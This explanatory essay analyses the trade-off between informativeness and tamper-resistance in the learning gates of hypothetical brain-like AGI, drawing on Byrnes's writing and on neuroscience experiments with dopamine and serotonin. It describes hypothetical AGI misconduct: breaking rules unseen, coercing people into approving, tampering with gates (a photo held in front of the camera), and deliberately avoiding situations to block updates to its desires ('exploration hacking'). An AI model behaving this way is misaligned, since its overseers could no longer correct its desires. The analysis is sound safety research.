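# The trade-off between informativeness and tamper-resistance in the learning gates of brain-like AGI

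## What a learning gate does in a brain-like AGI

A learning gate is a signal that controls whether, and how fast, experience can change the connections in some part of a learning system at a given moment. While the gate is shut, the system still perceives, thinks and acts, but those connections stay the same. Animal brains contain signals that work roughly this way. Many of them are neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine, noradrenaline and acetylcholine that spread widely and change how neurons respond and learn. An engineer could also build gates into an artificial system, and would have to choose what each one responds to.

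Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would invent technologies and carry out complex projects using algorithms similar to the human brain's. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes it as a yet-to-be-invented variation on actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a system through rewards. "Model-based" means the system plans with a learned model of the world, and "actor-critic" means one part proposes actions while another, the critic, estimates how good they are. Nobody has built such an AGI, so arguments about its gates rest on neuroscience and on reasoning about designs.

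### The two subsystems

*Two subsystems* (revised 2026), part of Byrnes's series introducing brain-like AGI, divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which "learns from scratch", and a Steering Subsystem, which holds innate rules. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. In this account, its outputs are useless at first and become useful only through learning within a lifetime. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its rules include getting goosebumps in the cold, and it sends rewards and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem. In Byrnes's simplified example, human and squirrel cortexes run vaguely similar algorithms but learn different things, because a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a human's rewards social status.

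Byrnes acknowledges in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026) that evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch, as would Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model the mind with probabilistic programs. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a sympathetic outside account, describes Byrnes's wider theory as far from validated in its details.

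If the claim holds, learned concepts such as debt, popularity and soy sauce exist in a brain only as patterns of activity that formed during one person's life, and the genome doesn't determine which neurons will take part in them. Evolution therefore could not have hardwired those neurons to an innate reaction. A programmer who writes the fixed part of an AGI before training faces the same obstacle. Byrnes thinks this is why the Steering Subsystem needs its own sensory processing, including innate detectors for simple patterns. For instance, a brainstem circuit that bypasses the visual cortex makes a mouse run from an expanding dark blob overhead.

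The learned part of a brain-like AGI, called the learner, would contain a world-model, which predicts what will happen, and a value function, which scores a thought or plan as good or bad. Byrnes treats the value function as the system's desires. The world-model can represent an outcome that the value function scores badly, just as a person can expect rain without wanting it. The system plans by searching for courses of action that are possible according to the world-model and that the value function scores highly.

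The learner also contains short-term predictors, which Byrnes describes in *The short-term predictor* (revised 2026). Each uses context signals to anticipate a supervisor signal, and produces an output. Suppose a golfer often hears someone shout "Fore!" and is hit in the face half a second later. The hit is the supervisor signal, the sound and everything else active in the brain are the context, and the output is a flinch. In the simplest version, the predictor finds which context signals tend to fire about 0.3 seconds before the supervisor signal and strengthens their connections to the output. Since the context can include any learned pattern, even the knowledge "I am playing golf" can come to trigger a flinch. Short-term predictors thus connect unlabelled concepts to innate reactions, and according to Asterisk, Byrnes proposes that the brain has hundreds to thousands of them doing this.

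### The three-factor rule

All of these learned parts change by changing connections. The classic account of how a connection between two neurons changes, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, needs two factors: activity in the sending neuron and a suitable state in the receiving one. A three-factor learning rule adds a modulating signal, without which the connection stays as it is. *SpikeAEC* (2026), which describes a brain-inspired controller for mobile robots, gives the rule in its standard form:

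Δw = η × M × e

Here Δw is the change in a connection's strength, or weight, and the learning rate η is a constant that scales the changes. Many connections share the modulator M, but each has its own eligibility trace e, a record that its two sides were recently active together. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, call the trace a flag that marks a "candidate weight change". Joint activity sets the flag, which then decays with a time constant τ. The candidate becomes an actual change only when M arrives.

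Take a connection of strength 0.50, with η = 0.1 and a trace that joint activity has just raised to 0.8. If M = 0, the change is 0.1 × 0 × 0.8 = 0, and the connection stays at 0.50 however strongly the two neurons fired. If M = 1, the change is 0.08 and the strength becomes 0.58. With τ at one second, a modulator that arrives one second late finds a trace of about 0.29 and adds only 0.03. After four seconds the trace is almost gone, so if the gate stays shut that long, the connection can learn almost nothing from the event unless the situation recurs. A connection with no trace does not change even at M = 1, so one signal broadcast across much of the brain can still produce specific learning.

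Theorists proposed eligibility traces decades before anyone measured how long they last. The experiments that Gerstner and colleagues review put the window at about a second in the striatum. Stimulating dopamine fibres during the paired activity or up to a second afterwards enlarged the contact points between neurons, while dopamine before the pairing or four seconds after it had no effect. In slices of cortex, noradrenaline strengthened connections when it came up to five seconds after the pairing, but not at ten. Serotonin weakened connections after a different pairing, with a window of about 2.5 seconds. In hippocampal slices, the window for dopamine was about a minute, though the dopamine flowed for some ten minutes rather than arriving as a brief signal. The gate has therefore been measured in some brain tissue, but these results don't establish which situations trigger the modulators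 in a living animal, and the safety argument depends on that.

### Gates and teaching signals

M covers both a gate, which sets whether and how fast a connection may change, and a teaching signal, which sets the direction of the change. The standard teaching signal in reinforcement learning is the reward prediction error, which is the actual reward minus the expected reward. It is positive when things go better than predicted and negative when they go worse, so it pushes the marked connections up or down. A gate has no such sign and ranges from shut to fully open.

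If G is the gate and δ is the teaching signal, the rule becomes Δw = η × G × δ × e. In the example above, a disappointing result with δ = −0.5 would lower the connection's strength by 0.04 if G = 1 and leave it unchanged if G = 0. Some existing models use nearly this rule. *Learning with three factors* (Kuśmierz, Isomura and Toyoizumi, 2017) describes networks in which a reward prediction error and a separate attention signal both multiply the trace. The attention signal limits change to the connections that took part in choosing the action.

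Brains do not clearly separate the teaching signal from the gate. Frémaux and Gerstner (2016), in *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules*, list several roles that M can play in the same equation. It can stand for reward minus expected reward, reward alone, surprise or novelty, or a constant, in which case modulation drops out and the connection follows the two-factor rule. They also warn against assigning each chemical a single role. Dopamine could carry a mixture of reward error and novelty, and so act as both a teaching signal and a gate. The two roles can be indistinguishable at the connection, where M = 0 may mean that the outcome matched the prediction and there was nothing to learn, or that there was plenty to learn but the gate was shut.

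Songbirds have a learning gate that depends on context. When a young male practises alone, he gets dopamine signals that track whether each note came closer to his tutor's song or further from it. When he sings to a mate, according to Asterisk, the same circuits suppress the error signals, and the song stays as he has learned it. Each note could still be judged against the tutor's song, but the teaching signal doesn't reach the bird's song circuits.

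### Why the timing of learning matters for safety

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes a brain-like AGI as continuously running two learning algorithms, one that updates the world-model and finds plans, and one that updates desires from reward. Hearing that the capital of Uganda is Kampala changes a person's world-model but not their desires, whereas trying a new activity and enjoying it creates a new desire. Byrnes thinks the world-learning has to stay on, since an AGI that stopped learning how the world works could not get anything important done. But he expects that an AGI could do without many desire-updates and remain very capable, because planning with a good world-model can achieve much of what learned habits would otherwise achieve. Designers could therefore gate desire-updates, though a gate might block too many or too few.

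A gate that is open at the wrong times leads to what Byrnes calls over-sculpting. A programmer's reward function will have flaws, and desire-updates pull the AGI's desires closer to that function, flaws included. If the reward includes human approval, an AGI can score well by coercing people into approving. Each time an AGI in training breaks a rule unnoticed and gains by it, the resulting update strengthens its desire to break rules unseen. A gate that stayed shut whenever nobody could check what had happened would block those updates.

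Under-sculpting happens when the gate is shut but should be open. The AGI keeps the desires it acquired early, which may depend on the order of its experiences or even on the random seed. Byrnes worries less about this path-dependence than about concepts that extrapolate poorly to new situations. Suppose training has made an AGI want "human flourishing", and a new technology then creates a situation that fits part of that idea but conflicts with the rest. A person would consider the situation from several angles, notice how each one felt, and form a view, guided by innate social reactions. An AGI that lacked those reactions, and whose desires no longer updated, would have to extrapolate from a fuzzy concept that nothing corrects. Researchers disagree about how bad the outcome would be. Byrnes expects it to be blatantly bad, but concedes that he has no crisp argument for this.

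Neither error is bad in every case. How much harm a wrongly shut gate does depends on the desires already in place. Someone who refuses an addictive drug because they don't want to start craving it is preventing a desire-update, and most people would call that wise, but an AGI that protected bad desires in the same way would be a disaster.

The simplest gate would let desires develop for a set period and then close for good. This resembles early stopping, in which machine-learning practitioners halt training before a model starts to fit the noise in its data. Early stopping works when the wanted pattern is simple and the model learns it before the unwanted detail. Byrnes doubts that an AGI would learn desires in that order. "Don't be misleading" is no simpler to learn than "don't get caught being misleading", since both require a model of what the other person believes. He expects the AGI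 to learn "don't get caught" first, because it connects directly to something the AGI can observe, other people's annoyance. If so, the AGI learns the wrong desire from the first update, and there is no time at which closing the gate would preserve good desires. Once closed, the gate would also block needed corrections along with harmful updates.

Byrnes finds it more promising to allow some updates and prevent others, depending on the situation. Using human compassion as an example, he hypothesises that the brain trains a detector of other people only while innate circuits are picking up a face, a voice or a human touch, and sets the detector's learning rate to zero the rest of the time. The detector still works when it isn't learning, so a person can feel for a distant friend without learning from the friend's absence to stop. Whether or not the brain does exactly this, the example changes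 the design problem from choosing when to stop updates to choosing which signals should control the gate.

### The dilemma

Two properties of a gate matter for that choice. Informativeness is how well the gate's state matches the situations in which learning should be on. A gate is less informative if it opens when learning does harm or stays shut when learning would help. Tamper-resistance is how little the learner can change the gate's state other than by a real change in the situation the gate is meant to track. For example, if a gate is supposed to open in the presence of a person, an AGI tampers with it by imagining a person to open it, but not by going and finding one.

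A gate controlled by a clock is hard to tamper with, at least as long as the AGI cannot reach its own code, but it is almost completely uninformative. The gates worth considering lie somewhere between this and a gate with full access to what the AGI knows. If a gate reads the learner's own representations, it can respond to the situations that matter, but anything that reshapes those representations, including the learner's own desires and plans, can then change when the gate opens. The learner can do little from within to alter a gate that reads only innate detectors, but such a gate responds only to simple sensory patterns, so it will often be open or shut at the wrong time.

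No single author appears to have stated the dilemma in this form. It combines separate arguments, most of them from Byrnes, about mechanisms similar to gates. The argument about informativeness comes from *The short-term predictor*, where he compares a learned flinch with a hardwired one. The hardwired circuit works from birth, but it cannot respond to "this particular room, which has a low ceiling", because it could not have been wired to a pattern that did not yet exist. *Reward Function Design* makes a similar point about reward, that an innate circuit can detect a big spider in view but has no direct way to detect that one is probably nearby and out of sight.

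The concern about the learner's influence comes from a debate over training AI systems on readings of their own internal states. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that optimising a system against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Byrnes agrees about language models, but his *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) argues that a brain-like design avoids the most direct version of the problem. In such a design, reward updates the system's desires, while the system learns its beliefs from prediction, so reward does not directly reshape the beliefs that the detector reads. Reward can still cause the problem indirectly. If the system happens upon a way of deceiving people that does not set off the detector, reward can make it use that deception more often.

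That argument needs an extra step to apply to gates, because a system that fools its reward function gets reward for doing so, whereas shutting a gate earns no reward in itself. The system needs another motive, and Byrnes suggests a plausible one in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. He argues that an AGI that wants the future to go a certain way will, by default, want to keep its current desires, since an AGI with different desires would stop working towards that future. He calls this a very strong default but does not call it inevitable, pointing out that people are often glad, looking back, that their desires changed.

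## Gates that read only innate sensory signals

One way to stop a learner's desires and plans from controlling a learning gate is to connect the gate only to the senses, through a fixed circuit. Mice have such a circuit for fleeing an expanding dark blob. The retina sends signals to the superior colliculus, a visual structure in the midbrain, and innate circuitry detects the blob and triggers running. A learning gate would use the same kind of path, except that the detector's output would set a learning rate instead of triggering running.

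Byrnes proposes such a gate in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. In his account, when innate brainstem circuits detect a spider, they turn the eyes, head and attention towards it. The short-term predictors that learn to anticipate the fright have a learning rate of zero unless the person is attending to what they see. So if a spider runs across the room while someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift, they stop daydreaming and learn to tense up at spiders and cobwebs but not at thoughts of Taylor Swift. Byrnes doesn't know how the brain would set the rate, but he suggests that acetylcholine might carry it or that the brainstem might send no error signal.

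### Wiring a gate before learning starts

A genome can specify this path because both ends are in predictable places before the animal has learned anything. Evolution could not have wired a gate to learned concepts, because their locations are not predictable in advance. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes adds that a mouse's visual cortex may never learn to represent expanding dark blobs.

Pixel 5,000 of a fixed camera's image records light from the same direction on every training run, so a programmer can write a detector that uses it before training starts. Unit 5,000 of an untrained network has no meaning yet, and the meaning it acquires will probably differ between runs with different random seeds. The programmer can search for units that carry a concept such as "person" once training is under way, but that is too late for a gate that has to control learning from the start.

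Brains process other senses twice, as they do vision. Taste goes to the gustatory cortex and also to a nucleus in the brainstem. Fruit flies send odours to the mushroom body, which learns, and also to the lateral horn. The neuroscientist David Linden regards the duplication as clumsy design, a result of evolution's lack of foresight, but Byrnes says he would put it into an AGI on purpose. An innate detector can trigger reactions that an animal must never get wrong. Humans may also have innate detectors for each other. Byrnes cites research on newborns, including work by Morton and Johnson from 1991, as evidence that the human brainstem forces attention onto faces.

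### From the superior colliculus to dopamine

Experiments on light and dopamine partly answer the question of whether brains connect crude detectors to anything like a gate. Dopamine neurons fire a short burst when something unexpected happens. On an influential view, the burst is a reward prediction error. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *Is the short latency dopamine burst too short to signal reinforcement error?*, questioned this view based on the burst's timing.

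*Sensory regulation of dopaminergic cell activity* (Overton, Vautrelle and Redgrave, 2014) gives the timings behind that doubt. After something appears in view, neurons in the superior colliculus respond within 40 to 60 milliseconds and dopamine neurons within 70 to 100. The cortical areas that recognise objects take 80 to 130, and the eyes don't start to move towards the event until 180 to 200. The dopamine burst therefore begins before the animal has looked at the object, and often before its cortex has identified it. A signal that early can indicate that something has happened, but it can hardly indicate whether the object is food.

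Overton and colleagues think the burst's speed helps the animal discover which of its actions caused an event. Because the burst arrives before the animal reacts, the brain's record of recent movements contains only those that might have caused the event. In terms of the three-factor rule, dopamine arrives while the eligibility traces on the right connections are still fresh.

Dommett, Coizet and colleagues (2005), in *How visual stimuli activate dopaminergic neurons at short latency*, tested how visual signals reach dopamine neurons in anaesthetised rats. Under the anaesthetic, a flash of light had no effect on these neurons. The neurons began to respond when the researchers used a drug to block inhibition in the superior colliculus, but not when they blocked inhibition in the visual cortex. Overton and colleagues, from the same research group, describe a direct connection from the colliculus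 to the dopamine regions, which anatomists have since traced in rats, cats and monkeys. Pain signals reach dopamine neurons through a different primitive relay, the parabrachial nucleus.

Neurons in the primate colliculus respond when things appear, disappear or move. Most of them are insensitive to shape, contrast and orientation, and the colliculus gets no input from the retinal cells that compare colours. Signals like these would make a very crude gate. They are also hard to reconcile with an innate face detector, which would have to respond at least roughly to shape. Byrnes isn't certain that the brain's innate visual detectors are in the colliculus proper, and mentions a neighbouring nucleus as an alternative.

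In the rat experiment, the drug opened a route that anaesthesia had closed. This showed that the colliculus can drive dopamine neurons, but not whether other areas can too. Takakuwa, Kato and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of visually-evoked reward expectation signals in dopamine neurons*, studied macaques with damage to the primary visual cortex on one side. The monkeys had learned that certain lights predicted juice. When the lights appeared in the affected part of the visual field, dopamine neurons still responded within about 100 milliseconds, and silencing the colliculus abolished the response. This is consistent with a subcortical route.

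Takakuwa, Redgrave and Isa (2018), in *Cortical visual processing evokes short-latency reward-predicting cue responses*, then ran the same test on the monkeys' intact side, where the visual cortex still worked. This time, silencing the colliculus made little difference. The nine dopamine neurons recorded throughout still responded to the light that predicted a large reward, after 100 milliseconds instead of 85, which was not a reliable difference. Nine cells is a small sample, and four of them fired significantly less on one test. The task also required little recognition, since the monkeys had practised for more than a year and the two lights differed only in position. Still, either route alone seems to be enough to produce a fast burst.

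A dopamine signal can be fast without being innate, since the visual cortex belongs to the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes suggests another way this could happen in *How is low-latency phasic dopamine so fast?*, which he labels a quick and poorly researched post. He proposes that the cerebellum might learn to copy what the amygdala does and deliver the same signal sooner. The claim that the colliculus was the main source of these bursts had puzzled him, and he read the 2018 result as a sign that Redgrave had changed his mind.

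There is also some doubt about what the collicular signal teaches. *Superior colliculus projections drive dopamine neuron activity and movement but not value*, a 2024 preprint, reports that stimulating the cells that run from the colliculus to the dopamine regions in rats excited dopamine neurons but did not act as a reward. The rats neither sought out nor avoided the place where they were stimulated. They did turn their heads, more strongly with repetition. The crude signal may therefore help an animal learn where to look without changing what it wants. If so, the best evidence that simple visual input reaches dopamine neurons does not show that this input gates desires.

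### What crudeness costs

Byrnes describes the brain's innate visual detectors as responding to simple patterns of blobs and motion. His example is a spider detector, which presumably evolved because venomous spiders were dangerous to early humans. Centipedes and harmless spiders also set it off, and it misses a venomous spider that looks odd and keeps still. The detector works well enough for triggering fright, because a false alarm causes only a brief scare, but a learning gate's mistakes can last longer because they affect what the system learns.

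A gate might allow an AGI's desires about people to update only when a built-in detector picks up a face or a voice. A poster or a television would open this gate. It would stay shut for a colleague who communicates by email, however much the AGI's actions affected them. A face is also poor evidence that anybody could check what the AGI had done, which is what mattered in the earlier case of the AGI that breaks rules unnoticed. Someone in the room may have no idea what is going on, and an AGI that successfully deceived that person would get its reward while the gate was open.

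An innate detector can respond more strongly to an artificial object than to the natural one. Ethologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus. Herring gull chicks, for instance, peck more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a parent's head. A gate with a graded output could have the same flaw, and the learning rate would then be highest in front of something that isn't a person.

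Instead of detecting blobs, the gate could use an image classifier that engineers train in advance, freeze, and connect to the camera without any input from the learner. The classifier would mistake fewer mannequins for people, and the learner's training could not alter it. But its categories would stay fixed, and a picture often doesn't show whether a person understands what they are approving. Better detectors improve the gate's handling of things that sensors can pick up directly much more than its handling of things they can't.

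### How insulated such a gate is

The supposed advantage of a gate that reads only innate sensory signals is that it is insulated from the learner's thoughts. Imagining a spider doesn't put a spider-shaped pattern on the retina, so it doesn't change a gate that depends only on the retina. In an artificial system, engineers can ensure this by leaving out any connection from the learner to the detector.

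Brains have such connections. The cortex projects heavily to the superior colliculus, and Bertram, Dahan and colleagues (2013), in *Cortical regulation of dopaminergic neurons*, tested whether cortical signals reach dopamine neurons. They stimulated the area of cortex that handles whisker sensations in anaesthetised rats. Single pulses had no effect on most dopamine neurons until the researchers blocked inhibition in the colliculus. Short trains of pulses changed the neurons' firing even without that block, and silencing the colliculus weakened or abolished the effect. The colliculus, which supplies the crude signal, can therefore also pass on signals from the learned part of the brain.

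This may explain why dopamine neurons respond to complicated pictures in two phases. According to Overton and colleagues, the early phase is much the same whatever the picture shows, while the later one, which peaks at around 160 milliseconds, depends on the reward that the picture predicts. They suggest that the later phase carries information from the cortex, perhaps by way of the colliculus. If they are right, the same neurons combine a crude early signal with a more informative one that arrives less than a tenth of a second later.

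The detector itself can also learn. Zhang, Dufour and colleagues (2026), in *The superior colliculus gates dopamine responses to conditioned stimuli*, showed rats a flash of light and one second later stimulated their dopamine regions electrically, as a substitute for a reward. Over 60 pairings, the deep layers of the colliculus came to respond strongly to the flash, and the response shrank again within ten minutes once the reward stopped. Stimulation that came before the flash, or three seconds after it, did not have this effect. Nor did the response grow when the researchers blocked certain dopamine or serotonin receptors in the colliculus. In mice, blocking the dopamine receptors there cut the dopamine that the flash released in the striatum to about 24% of the usual amount, though this figure comes from only three animals. (Redgrave is one of the authors, so he has evidently not given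 up on the colliculus.)

Dopamine from a reward can therefore train a detector that later triggers dopamine. *Collicular circuits supporting the perceptual, motor and cognitive demands of ethological environments*, a 2023 review, draws a similar conclusion from monkeys. It rejects the view of the colliculus as a "set saliency detector" because monkeys' collicular neurons respond more strongly to a target that predicts a larger reward. An engineer could still build a detector that never changes and takes no input from the learner, but could not cite the visual input to dopamine neurons as a working example, because in animals that input is neither fixed nor isolated.

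Even with perfect internal isolation, the learner partly controls what the detector receives, because it chooses where to go and where to point its camera. An AGI that wanted the gate open could put a photograph of a face in front of the lens. This is tampering, because the gate responds as if a person were there when nobody is. An AGI that wanted the gate shut could stay away from people or do all its work through text. This isn't tampering under the definition used so far, because no person is present and the gate correctly stays shut. The AGI could therefore prevent any update it didn't want, even if the gate were completely tamper-resistant.

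In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes calls this kind of avoidance "deliberate incomplete exploration". In reinforcement learning, exploration means trying new actions and getting into new situations. It is incomplete if the AI never encounters some situation that its reward function would score highly and that would have given it a new desire, and deliberate if the AI stays away because it doesn't want that desire. For example, Byrnes has never smoked, because he doesn't want to become addicted. His brain's innate response to nicotine is unchanged, and he hasn't needed to interfere with it because no nicotine reaches his brain.

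The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses the term "exploration hacking" for something similar. Byrnes finds the term misleadingly negative, because an AGI could also use the behaviour to protect good desires from a flawed reward function. The AGI would be acting on a general wish to keep its current desires. Byrnes gives the example of a man in the middle of a successful nuclear disarmament campaign who refuses a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is.

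Avoidance has limits. The AGI must understand itself well enough to predict how a situation would change it, and must be able to act on that prediction. It also gives up whatever else the situation had to offer. Operators can see avoidant behaviour, such as a robot turning its camera away from people, whereas a change in the robot's thoughts may leave no visible trace. But they may not recognise the behaviour as avoidance, since there are many innocent reasons to work alone.

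### When a crude gate might be enough

Programmers can make a crude gate err less often by controlling the AGI's surroundings during training, because a detector's error rate depends on its surroundings as well as its design. In a building without posters or screens, where everyone the AGI meets is a supervisor who knows what the AGI is doing, a simple face detector is nearly as good as a detector of informed supervision. The programmers can also decide whom the AGI meets and when, which leaves it little chance to avoid anybody or stage an encounter.

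The reply is strongest early in training, when the AGI knows too little about itself to avoid situations on purpose. Byrnes holds a related view about attention. He expects an AGI to need some innate push to attend to people and language, because curiosity alone might lead it to study patterns in clouds forever, but he thinks it might need this push only at the start.

If the programmers keep using the same gate after the AGI leaves the building, the AGI will encounter screens, recordings and strangers who know nothing about its work, and a face will no longer be strong evidence of supervision. If they shut the gate permanently, the AGI will carry desires it formed in the building into situations it never encountered there, which is the under-sculpting problem again. Making the building more like the outside world would help with that, but each added poster, screen or uninformed visitor brings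 back the errors that the controlled environment was meant to prevent.

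## Gates that read learned representations

A gate could avoid many of a face detector's mistakes by drawing on what the learner already knows. At any moment some of the learner's units are active and others are not. That pattern, written as a list of numbers z, is the learner's current representation of its situation. The simplest gate of this kind takes a weighted sum of the pattern and squashes the result:

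g = σ(u · z)

Each weight in the list u sets how strongly one unit pushes the gate open or, if the weight is negative, shut. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the weighted total into a number between 0 (shut) and 1 (fully open), which replaces G in the learning rule. A neuron similarly adds up its inputs and fires accordingly, so a neuromodulator cell with inputs from the cortex could in principle compute such a gate.

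Suppose one unit is active when an AGI believes somebody is watching it, a second is active when it believes this person understands the task, and a third is always active. Their weights are 3, 3 and −4. With nobody watching, the gate is almost shut, at 0.02. It rises to 0.27 for an observer who doesn't understand the task and to 0.88 for one who does. A colleague who follows the work by email could open this gate without the AGI seeing a face, while a poster of a face would leave it shut. In a real network, the belief would probably be spread over many units, but a weighted sum can often still detect it.

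The gate can therefore respond to anything the learner represents in a form that a weighted sum can read. That includes what another person believes, which a gate would need to distinguish an informed supervisor from a deceived one. It also includes the learner's own uncertainty, which depends on how the input compares with the learner's expectations, not on the input alone.

The same access creates two difficulties. Programmers cannot write down u in advance, because they don't know which units will learn to represent what. The gate also depends on the learner's beliefs, even when they are wrong. If the AGI mistakenly thinks that its supervisor understands the task, the gate still opens to 0.88.

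Brains have connections that could support such a gate. The cortex sends signals to dopamine neurons through the superior colliculus, and also to the nuclei that release serotonin and noradrenaline. Neuroscientists have silenced or damaged parts of the cortex to find out what those signals do. Many of these experiments measured only how the neuromodulator neurons fired, and a change in firing doesn't establish that an animal learned differently.

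### Dopamine and hidden states

Starkweather, Gershman and Uchida (2018), in *Medial prefrontal cortex shapes dopamine reward prediction errors under state uncertainty*, trained mice to expect a reward between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds after an odour. Four mice got the reward every time, and another four got it on 90% of trials. On rewarded trials, both groups experienced the same odour, wait and reward, but a long wait meant to the first group that the reward must be close, while it gave the second group growing evidence that no reward was coming.

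Bayes' rule gives the size of that effect. When the odour appears, the second group's chance of a reward is 90%. About half of the rewards would have come within two seconds, so if none has come by then, the chance that one is still on its way is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. Once 95% of the rewards would have come, it is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.10), or 31%. Whether a reward is coming is a hidden state, a fact that the animal has to infer because it can't sense it directly.

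The dopamine neurons responded as if this inference were one of their inputs. In the first group, their response to the reward shrank with longer waits. In the second group it grew, because a late reward was more surprising.

The researchers then used a drug to silence neurons on one side of the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that projects to dopamine neurons both directly and through the striatum. This had no detectable effect in the first group, but in the second it abolished the average increase in dopamine response to reward with waiting time. In the second group, 29 of 41 dopamine neurons responded more strongly to later rewards in control sessions, whereas 24 of 47 responded less strongly to them with the cortex silenced. The neurons still paused at the right moment when an expected reward failed to arrive, so the mice had not lost track of time. Starkweather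 and colleagues reproduced the results with a model in which the belief that a reward was coming stayed at 100%, instead of falling, in 60% of simulations.

The effect was statistically modest, and the mice licked in anticipation of the reward just as before. The experiment is good evidence that the prefrontal cortex contributes an estimate of uncertainty to dopamine firing, but it did not test whether the mice learned differently.

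The orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes, contributes other information. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* (Zhang, Takahashi and colleagues, 2024) built on an earlier experiment in which the same laboratory had damaged this area on one side of rats' brains. The rats smelled an odour and then went to one of two wells, where the size or delay of the reward changed from one block of trials to the next. Two odours told the rat which well to use, and a third left the choice to the rat. On the free-choice trials, dopamine neurons in intact rats fired more when the rat was about to go to the better well. The odour was the same for either choice, so the difference must have come from the rat's impending choice. This difference was absent in rats with the damage, although their dopamine neurons still responded differently to the two odours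 that dictated a well.

Among several simulations of the damage, the best fit to the recordings came from removing information about which situation the rat was in, including what it was about to do. Removing the expected value of the reward gave a poor fit. Cortical input to dopamine neurons can therefore reflect the animal's plans as well as its beliefs about the world. A learning gate with the same input could open or shut depending on what the learner intends.

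The 2024 experiment repeated the task in rats with damage to the hippocampus. Their dopamine neurons lost information about which block of trials the rat was in, a longer-lasting hidden state. Another experiment, *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors*, changed the flavour of a reward without changing its value. Dopamine neurons in intact rats fired more at the new flavour, but damage to either the hippocampus or the orbitofrontal cortex abolished this response. Because the value stayed the same, the response is hard to explain as an error about the amount of reward. It looks more like a surprise signal, which could control a gate.

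There is less evidence about learning itself. In *Belief state representation in the dopamine system*, Babayan, Uchida and Gershman (2018) trained mice on two reward sizes, then occasionally gave them sizes in between. The dopamine response was consistent with the mice inferring which of the two familiar situations they were in, rather than simply rising with reward size. The strength of the response predicted how their behaviour changed afterwards. This links inference-based dopamine signals to learning, but only by correlation.

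In *Dopaminergic and prefrontal basis of learning*, mice made visual judgements for rewards, and inactivating their medial prefrontal cortex just before the outcome made them learn more from it. Prefrontal activity before the outcome matched the value that the mouse expected from its choice, so inactivation may have removed some of that expectation and made the reward prediction error larger. The extra learning would then come from a larger teaching signal δ, and the gate G may have stayed the same. Alternatively, the cortex may normally hold the gate partly shut.

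### Serotonin and control over shocks

A simple sensory detector cannot pick up whether an animal can control a threat. Amat, Baratta and colleagues (2005) studied this kind of control in *Medial prefrontal cortex determines how stressor controllability affects behavior*, using pairs of rats that received identical electric shocks to the tail. One rat could end each shock for both by turning a wheel, while the other rat's wheel did nothing. The shocks started and stopped at the same moments for both rats, so nerves in the tail carried no information about which rat was in control.

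*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023), a review by researchers who developed this line of work, defines control by comparing the probability that the shock ends if the animal acts with the probability that it ends if the animal doesn't. If the shock ends in a given second with probability 0.8 after the rat turns the wheel and 0.1 otherwise, the difference of 0.7 measures the rat's control. For the other rat, the two probabilities are equal, so the difference is zero. A brain can estimate this difference only by tracking its own actions and their results over many shocks.

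Uncontrollable shocks strongly activate serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, in the brainstem, whereas controllable shocks cause only a brief rise in serotonin there. Baratta and colleagues think it unlikely that the nucleus detects by itself whether a shock is controllable, because it has only about 30,000 neurons in a rat and lacks the necessary sensory and motor inputs. Almost all of its direct cortical input comes from the medial prefrontal cortex, which excites local inhibitory cells and so reduces the activity of the serotonin neurons.

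When the researchers silenced this part of the cortex, rats with a working wheel still turned it as well as before. But their serotonin neurons responded as if the rats had no control, and the rats later learned poorly when they had to escape shocks in a different box. Silencing made no difference to rats whose wheel did nothing. The shock therefore seems to drive the serotonin neurons, and the cortex restrains them when the rat has control.

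The same laboratory later did the reverse, using a drug to activate the prefrontal cortex in rats that could not stop the shocks. The serotonin response was weak, and the rats afterwards learned to escape normally. In terms of the formula, the experimenters changed z but not the situation, and the output changed with z. This is direct evidence that a neuromodulator signal can depend on cortical activity even when that activity no longer matches the animal's actual situation.

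It is less clear whether this signal counts as a learning gate. For two or three days after uncontrollable shocks, rats are poor at learning to escape and learn fear too readily, and blocking the serotonin neurons' activity prevents both effects. But serotonin also acts directly on behaviour, for instance by inhibiting escape movements. A rat that fails to escape may have learned what to do but be unable to do it, so its failure doesn't establish that a gate stopped its connections from changing.

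The evidence of plasticity is better in the cortex. Amat, Paul and colleagues (2006), in *Previous Experience with Behavioral Control over Stress*, gave male rats 100 shocks, about one a minute, and exposed them to uncontrollable shocks a week later. Rats that could stop the first shocks released much less serotonin during the second session, about as much as controllable shocks normally cause. Injecting a drug that blocks protein production into the prefrontal cortex around the first session abolished this later protection, but injecting it before the second session did not. Lasting changes in connections generally require new proteins, so the first session had probably changed the cortex itself. Learning can therefore change the cortical input to a neuromodulator nucleus, and the same event can produce a different signal a week later.

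Most of this work used male rats. In females, according to Baratta and colleagues, having control does not reduce the serotonin response, even though females turn the wheel just as effectively. They appear to learn the action as a habit, using a circuit that bypasses the prefrontal cortex. When the researchers blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the females' prefrontal cortex, the females relied less on that circuit, and having control protected them too. A learning gate that reads from one part of the learner can therefore miss what another part has learned.

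### Noradrenaline and the rate of learning

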